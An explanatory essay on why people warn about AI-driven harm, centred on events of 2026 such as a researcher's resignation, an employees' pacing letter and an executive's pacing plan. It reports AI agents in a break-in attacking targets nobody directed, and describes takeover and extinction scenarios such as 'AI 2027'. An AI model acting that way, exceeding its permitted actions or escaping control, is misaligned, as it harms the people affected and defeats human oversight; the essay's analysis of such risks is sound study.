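# Why people warn of AI-driven harm, and whether their warnings are believed

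## What counts as a warning, and the warnings of September 2026

People have warned about thinking machines for nearly as long as there have been computers. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said he expected machines to end up in charge of people. Within ten years Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, had cautioned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to stop them. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recalls both men and reports that, more strangely, many of the loudest warnings now come from the companies that build AI, above all Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These firms sell the technology they describe as dangerous, so people argue over whether the danger is real, whether the warners believe what they say, and what they want from saying it.

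A warning is a public statement that AI may cause serious harm, made so that others will act on it. Private fears do not count, and neither do forecasts published only to be accurate. People of very different standing give such warnings, and they predict very different events.

### Who warns, and of what

The heads of AI companies know their firms' plans and unreleased models, and they have the most money at stake in public opinion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have given warnings. Employees see much of the same evidence but have less say over what the company does with it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Former employees no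 longer need an employer's goodwill, but their inside knowledge goes out of date.

Academics and campaigners mostly work outside the AI companies. Academics draw on their research, while campaigners choose their words to get action on the danger. Officials are an odd case because they are usually the audience for a warning and can act on it themselves. Some people belong to more than one category, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning. He is an academic and a former Google employee, and he left the company in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk.

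The harms differ at least as much as the speakers. Extinction is the gravest and the hardest to check, since it depends on systems that do not exist yet and cannot be tested by waiting to see. Speakers often give an extinction estimate, a stated probability that AI will kill all or nearly all humans (insiders call this "p(doom)"). Warnings about cyberattack have more evidence behind them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. The evidence on biological weapons falls somewhere in between. ABC7 reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked research by users that could have led to such weapons. Job loss is a different kind of harm, because it need not kill anyone and official statistics will eventually show whether it happened.

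Any of these warnings may concern misuse, where a person with bad aims uses an AI system that works as designed, or loss of control, where the system does something nobody asked for. A speaker may warn of both in one sentence, and a listener who rejects the warning about loss of control may still accept the one about misuse.

In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted people in the AI risk debate by outlook. Their "doomsayers" fear extinction, their "reformers" care about present harms such as biased policing software, and their "warriors" talk of national security and competition with China. They also attributed motives to each camp, judging the doomsayers sincere and some of the warriors interested in money. Part of their scheme is now dated. In 2023 they could describe extinction as a far-future worry,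 but the people warning of it in 2026 talk about a timescale of years.

### Four questions about a warning

An electrician tells a householder that the wiring is unsafe and needs replacing. The electrician would like the job, but the wiring may still be unsafe, and the householder can find out by having it checked. Now suppose a kind neighbour with nothing to sell gives the same warning, but is wrong, having mistaken an old stain for a scorch mark.

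A listener can ask four questions about either of them: whether the speaker believes it, why the speaker is saying it and doing so in public, whether it is true, and whether it is useful to the listener. Each question needs its own evidence, and much of the disagreement over AI warnings comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

Showing that a warning serves the speaker does not show that the speaker is lying, because a person can believe a warning and also gain from it. An electrician may be sure that the wiring is dangerous and also want to be paid to fix it. A company head may fear AI and also see that new rules would hurt competitors more than their own company.

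Whether a warning about AI is true depends on what AI systems can do and how people deploy them, and only indirectly on the speaker's interests. A listener who cannot inspect the evidence has to decide how far to trust the speaker, and a financial interest is a fair reason to trust them less. That weakens the testimony but is not evidence that AI is safe. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* applies the point to people who leave AI companies and speak out. Podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups give them a real incentive to do so, but that incentive does not invalidate what they say.

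A warning can also be true but not useful, if it leaves its audience with nothing to do. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that the most widely read warning of September left people anxious and did not tell them how to respond. Usefulness may also depend on the audience, since a legislator can propose a law and most readers of a social media post cannot.

### Forerunners, 2014 to 2023

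Three earlier texts led up to these warnings. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways that killed them, and that its makers might get only one chance to prevent this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, were among the signatories, who gave various reasons for signing when researchers later asked. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio,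 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with several hundred researchers and public figures. The statement gave no mechanism, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives the day as Tuesday, but the copy of one post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is timestamped four minutes past midnight on the 9th, presumably because of time zones. Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and only the last four months or so at Anthropic. He left two months before his equity would have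 vested.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and towards systems able to improve themselves. In the thread, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* gives at length, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. Coxon told CNN that current models carried no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

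In the warning's most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. This is a claim about what other people think, and it could be true even if AI were harmless. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made much the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that Coxon was well placed to testify to thinking that was common, though presumably not universal, inside the two companies, but held that other parts of the warning were speculative or beyond Coxon's expertise.

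Colleagues confirmed the report that same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior staff were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In a follow-up post that appears in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

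Coxon gave a date about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over a ten-year period, as a personal view. Neither said that extinction was likely.

When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure on 9 September, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. His answer is therefore not a second, independent estimate of the risk.

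By 10 September Coxon's post had passed 150 million views. Lichtenberg compared this with two earlier resignations with similar messages. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing, since public hostility to data centres had grown sharply during 2026. He also cited the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so Coxon's larger audience is no evidence that he was closer to the truth than Leike or Sharma.

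Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. But at a defence industry conference on 10 September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described the warnings as a "doom loop" that expressed fear of data centres and of change. He said that markets, industry cooperation and work with government could contain the harms. Michael had his own interest in the matter. According to 杨, in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Such interests are not enough to refute either Michael or Anthropic's Hubinger.

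Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind about speed: AI had begun to accelerate the building of AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Within six to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His plan had three steps:

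- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

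Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones of that time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The essay's warning is mainly meant to encourage preparation, and it is much more specific than Coxon's thread.

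Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on similar terms, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own 2023 warning. Hassabis also backed the call. He had published a proposal for a US-led global watchdog in July, according to a later Financial Express column. The strength of this support is open to doubt. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy.

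### The first accusations

Coxon had expected disbelief, and the original thread included an assurance that it was "not a marketing stunt". Even so, Axios was already reporting on 9 September that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Axios's own writers disagreed, having talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies who sounded increasingly frightened. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described left-leaning critics who reflexively said that the warners were just trying to scare people. On 16 September Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. President Donald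 Trump called the fear of rogue AI a hoax.

Other hostile replies made no such accusation. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded angrily to Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport thought the Anthropic staff believed what they said, and he traced that belief to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. He also doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense", but he was commenting on AI and did not address what the warners believe.

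Writing on 17 September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) said he believed that Amodei meant every word. But he objected that each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, that evaluators without government power behind them would end up captured by the company, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" on the stock market. A day later, plaintiffs in California took the talk of slowing down at face value and sued leading AI companies, accusing them of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, on the ground that paying subscribers would get less for their money.

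## Warning to prepare institutions and warning to alarm the public

Jacob Coxon signed the AI employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", six weeks before resigning from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger signed it too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes both names in a list copied from the letter's website on 28 July. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts on X in September were far more frightening than the letter, which does not mention anyone dying.

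Some people warn of a harm so that institutions will plan, regulate or build defences before it occurs. Others want to frighten an audience enough that it demands action. Both groups have explained their reasons at length, and judging by Coxon's summer, one person can warn for both reasons.

### A forecast as a planning tool

Emergency planners often act on forecasts of things that will probably not happen. Suppose a river authority tells a town council on Tuesday that there is a 10% chance of the river flooding the high street by Thursday night. That gives the council a scenario, a probability and a lead time of two days. The council adds a response by assigning a particular crew to put up flood barriers if the probability is above a set level. Without the scenario, the crew would not know where to put the barriers. If the barriers took three days to put up, two days' notice would be too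 short, however accurate the forecast.

The probability matters because precautions cost money. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the chance of the flood. On average the precaution pays when p × L is greater than C, which is when p is greater than C/L. If the barriers cost £20,000 to put up and would prevent £400,000 of damage, the council should put them up at any chance above 5%. At a 10% chance there will usually be no flood, but that does not mean the forecast was wrong or the decision foolish.

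Forecasts about AI fit this scheme badly in one respect, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. An assigned response is easier to specify. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would halt development when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It also notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests.

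Planners also write scenarios to see what decisions they would face. CFG, a European think tank, lists Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways used in climate research as precedents for its own AI scenarios. CFG uses these to find the points at which policymakers would have to choose, rather than to predict a single outcome.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI scenario. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and staff find signs that the newest system is working against them. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and AI has killed almost everyone by 2030, while in the other they slow down for a few months and people remain in control.

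*AI 2027* says that its scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, and that its goal is predictive accuracy. It compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even though nobody can predict how such a war would go. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they denied trying to bring about what they described and said they hoped it would not happen. Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen.

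"AI 2027" was meant to do more than forecast accurately. Eli Lifland explained the team's other aims to Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said a concrete story gives people something definite to disagree with, helps those who agree decide what to work on, and reaches a wide audience because the danger feels more pressing than it does in an abstract argument. Reaching people in this way is an attempt to persuade them, which makes "AI 2027" a warning as well as a forecast.

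Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be right. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being right throughout. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI has in the scenario. The story is therefore more useful to planners as a way to test whether a policy would work than as a single prediction. Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not find political assumptions that made it realistic, which matters for any plan that relies on a long voluntary pause.

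From a planner's point of view, the reception was mixed. Lifland told Filan that "AI 2027" got far more attention than the team's median expectation, but that few people wrote good rival scenarios and many fixed on the year in the title, which the team has since revised. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, more than a year after the forecast. The team describes the sequel, in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo about it for Lawfare, uses the team's term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would play out.

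### The employees' letter of July 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Zvi reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may therefore need the option to buy time, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

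The dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is that every company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows alone loses ground to the rest. Altman, who called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden". In the flood example, the river determines how much notice the town gets, whereas the signatories want a way to give themselves more notice.

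People can accept this request without agreeing about the danger. Designing a mechanism for slowing AI requires giving up much less than using it, so by the C/L comparison a much smaller probability of disaster justifies the design work. Several of the 70 people who left public comments made similar arguments. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that may never be needed, but wrote that it "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a carefully researched attempt would be better than a sudden one. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines worried that many slowdown proposals concentrate control of AI, and expected a mechanism invented in a crisis to be bad.

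The design work carries risk because a government with the means to slow AI may use them badly. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted for this reason. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

The letter had 1,134 signatures in akrolsmir's copy, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Most employees did not sign. A count that Zvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share who signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These percentages do not show what the other employees think, since some may never have seen the letter and others may have worried about their jobs.

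Zvi, who supports the letter, thinks the drafters chose their words to get as many signatures as possible. They asked for groundwork rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier letters had "pause", and left out the worst outcomes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". This broad appeal made the letter vague. It describes a scenario and names the government that should act, but it includes no probability, no date, and no event that should trigger a slowdown. It also requests a plan without proposing one. Zvi thinks including more would have been a serious mistake.

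Some signatories were much more frightened than the text's wording suggests. David Clyde of OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's actions insane and suicidal. News coverage also lost the text's careful wording. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a request for the means to slow down as a call to slow down.

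### What the signatories of an earlier letter had in mind

For a course in spring 2023, two MIT students asked early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, *Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions, about one in four, and they interviewed 21 people. Contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

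Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

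These signatories signed the letter for the effect they thought it would have, which could be preparing institutions or alarming the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would help cautious companies justify their caution. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Perilli saw no other way to get so much attention from the press and officials. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

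The letter refers to an out-of-control race to build minds that nobody could reliably control, but a large majority of those surveyed did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it describe. They talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. An exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that if powerful AI has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should pursue it.

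Struckman and Kupiec described their sample as exceptionally small and biased, and the people with the most reservations may have been the keenest to explain them. Although the survey cannot establish what share of all signatories thought this way, it shows that prominent experts signed a warning about extinction without believing its main claim. A long list of names is therefore weak evidence that the signatories share the fear expressed in the text.

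### The case for alarm

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause in comments that Zvi reproduces, and called it decent "by the standards of 2024". He was glad that AI employees had admitted that society might need to buy time, but he thought they were playing down the danger. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If they disagreed like that about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, it would close immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying how much it could help commuters.

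Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the full case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They think ordinary planning cannot deal with superintelligence. A town that floods can build a higher barrier, but on their account a superintelligence with its own goals would leave nobody alive to improve the plan. Soares also does not expect security measures to hold once AI is rapidly improving itself. If they are right, nothing done after the disaster has begun will work, and the only useful response is not to build the system. Many governments would have to act together to prevent it from being built, and they are unlikely to do so unless many people understand the danger and want it stopped.

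They also think calm language misleads. Some people who fear extinction prefer to talk to officials about deepfakes or terrorists using chatbots. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, replies that listeners notice when people argue for a point they consider secondary. He adds that a policy on deepfakes will not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may not be time to move people gradually from one subject to the other.

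In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had told its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that such a small request had looked "fishy" to politicians, who took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies because somebody who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report. He admitted that the episode fitted both views.

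His better evidence is the reception of the book. Of seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Soares acknowledged that most of the famous people they emailed cold did not answer, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although a few praised the book in private. An endorsement also does not mean that a policy will follow. The friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 was impressed but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023. A later section covers experiments on whether fear makes people act.

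Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the drafts of "AI 2027" to make them more readable, reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noticed that moderates and MIRI both say what they believe, and that each also thinks its own message is more persuasive. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with government and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases. Both theories of persuasion deserve some suspicion, because each supports what its proponents already wanted to say.

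Someone who shares Soares's beliefs can alarm the public without exaggerating, because an accurate description of those beliefs will frighten people. Soares wants people to say what they actually believe, and he warns that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. Sounding the alarm also does not mean giving up hope. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced in an April Fool's Day post in 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment. Three years later, he and Soares wrote a book for the public. Soares explained that they did so because the message had begun to work in private meetings with officials.

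Pause campaigners also address the public directly. A PauseAI leaflet relies on famous names, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the eventual loss of control and the UN Secretary-General on "deafening" alarm bells. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Because lifting the ban would depend partly on public support, campaigners have a reason to try to influence public opinion.

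### Hans Jonas and the bad prognosis

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for listening to frightening forecasts long before the debate about AI. He was thinking mainly of environmental damage and genetic engineering when he wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that modern technology has effects so large and distant that experience is a poor guide to them, and that people often discover what they value only when they see it threatened. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine the worst long-term effects of their actions, and a second duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagine, because harm to people not yet born does not frighten anyone automatically. Jonas called this a heuristics of fear, because fear helps people find out what they must protect.

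Jonas held that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. He argued that a large gamble has many ways to fail and few ways to succeed. Evolution works in small steps and can survive mistakes, but technology changes in large steps and gathers momentum that makes it hard to reverse. Above all, people may risk their own lives for a great improvement, but nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence for one, since humanity can live without the improvement. Jonas also defended people who warn of disasters that never happen. They warn in order to prevent the disaster, so it is unfair to laugh at them if they succeed.

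The main objection is that this would let any feared outcome justify any precaution. In the flood example, if the loss L is treated as infinite, then C/L is zero, and the smallest chance of disaster justifies the most expensive precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argued that strong precautionary principles forbid every course of action, because precautions carry risks too. For example, someone who fears superintelligence can use Jonas's rule to demand a halt, and someone else can use it to forbid the halt by imagining a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped, or a war that begins when one country enforces the halt on another.

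Jonas limited his rule to dangers that threaten humanity as a whole, but this excludes little, because anyone can invent a story that ends in extinction. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a better limit in 2006. He argued that it is reasonable to plan for the worst case when the outcomes being considered are realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities for them, people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because many people expect AI to cure diseases and care a great deal about that.

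Koppel's 1% argument is close to Jonas's, although it requires someone to show that the chance is as high as 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need Jonas's argument, because they think extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence. At that probability, an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits already rules out building it, so their case depends on whether their estimate is right.

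### Telling the purposes apart

A reader can usually tell a warning's purpose from its audience, how specific its request is, how much uncertainty the author admits and whether there is a plan. "Pacing the Frontier" is mainly meant to prepare institutions, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mainly meant to alarm the public. A letter of 4 September 2026 from the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety has both purposes (New York State Assembly, 2026).

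| | "Pacing the Frontier" | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | State lawmakers' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The US government | General readers | AI companies, with the public looking on |
| Request | Support work on tools for pacing AI | Stop the building of superintelligence everywhere | Coordinate to pace development |
| Uncertainty | "Real risk"; society "may need" to buy time | Almost none about the outcome if someone builds it | Pacing is "likely" the only way to prevent catastrophe |
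| Plan | Asks others to make one | An international ban | Names the remedy, not the steps |

The audience is the most useful of these clues, because an author who wants a plan carried out will write to people who can do it. In the review *More Was Possible*, Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the large majority who have never followed arguments about AI safety. Those readers can demand a ban, though others would have to impose it.

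A warning meant to alarm the public can still make a specific request. A worldwide ban, which is classed here as alarm, is a more definite request than support for an effort to develop tools. It helps to ask whether readers could do what the author wants. A warning that gives a number can also alarm people, as Hubinger's "more than 10%" did just as well as a flat prediction would have. A planner also needs a date and some account of what would change the figure. Lifland told Filan that the "AI 2027" team wrote a second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

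The state lawmakers' letter mixes the two purposes within a few lines. The lawmakers described the recent behaviour of AI models as alarming and as a "warning shot to us all", and said that essential systems were at risk. They used this alarm to press the leading companies to work together on pacing. They referred to the companies as "they", which suggests that they also had other readers in mind. The companies could do what the lawmakers asked, and Amodei proposed a version of it eight days later. But in this passage the lawmakers did not say what would trigger a slowdown or who would check that a company had slowed down.

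By the same test, Coxon's September thread was an alarm text, because it addressed the whole public and offered no plan. The difference from his July petition does not show that he had changed his mind, since he may have believed the same thing both times and worded it differently for the government and the public.

The test also cannot distinguish an honest preparedness text from a self-interested one. A company seeking rules that suit it would also write to the government in measured language with a specific request, and critics have said that the legislation Amodei outlined in November would suit his own company.

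## The view that warnings sell the product

A company might also warn of danger to attract customers and investors, and many critics think such warnings work. In March 2023, the week the pause letter came out, Brian Merchant asked in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* why a chief executive would keep saying publicly that his own product worried him. Altman had just called himself "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling. Merchant answered that the fear was good for business. Companies that buy automation want powerful technology, so a fearsome reputation does not put them off.

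Merchant also argued that someone who seriously feared a product would not add it to a search engine open to billions of people, as Altman's company, OpenAI, had just done with Microsoft's Bing. Altman's defence was that OpenAI had to release its systems early to make its mistakes while little was at stake.

### Criti-hype and "doom trolling"

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for a related habit: criticism that repeats and strengthens a technology's inflated claims. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the word to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow calls selling them a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds has accepted the company's sales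 claim, but reacts to it with horror instead of delight.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the same comparison for AI in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She quoted the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had pointed out that advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. She suggested that investors and job applicants might feel the same about a machine that can become superintelligent.

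Vinsel was complaining about critics, who usually gain nothing when the company they attack sells more. Later writers have applied his idea to the companies themselves. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called their warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that people who promote AI and people who dread it are more alike than they look, since both say it is very powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaped AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors.

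Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did the equivalent when it published a report on AI that improves itself. He argues that if the companies believe their products may cause widespread harm, they should stop making them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

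Both halves of the dilemma are accusations, but only the second is of insincerity. People often fail to do what their beliefs require, and Coxon says many Anthropic staff think that stopping would leave the work to somebody worse. Newport finds that excuse absurd on ethical grounds, but in his reply to Hubinger he accepted that the company's staff meant what they said.

The communication scholar Michael Serazio makes a more modest claim that is harder to refute. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that Coxon and Amodei contribute to the sales pitch whether they intend to or not. Because this claim is about the effects of warnings, a critic would also need evidence of a company's intent to show that it warns in order to sell.

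### How fear could help a sale

Serazio links danger to power by joking that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. The inference works better for some dangers than for others. A model that can break into computers can also find the weaknesses that a company needs to repair, so a warning about misuse by hackers describes an ability worth paying for. But a warning about loss of control describes a product that does things nobody asked for, and a manager who hears that AI agents attacked targets of their own choosing may not want to give them access to the company's email. Extinction warnings are also mostly about systems that nobody can buy yet.

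Fear of being left behind is a more plausible reason for companies to buy. Merchant doubted that OpenAI could cover its costs with $20 monthly subscriptions and expected it to depend on contracts with large firms. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s often automated because they feared competitors would do so first, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

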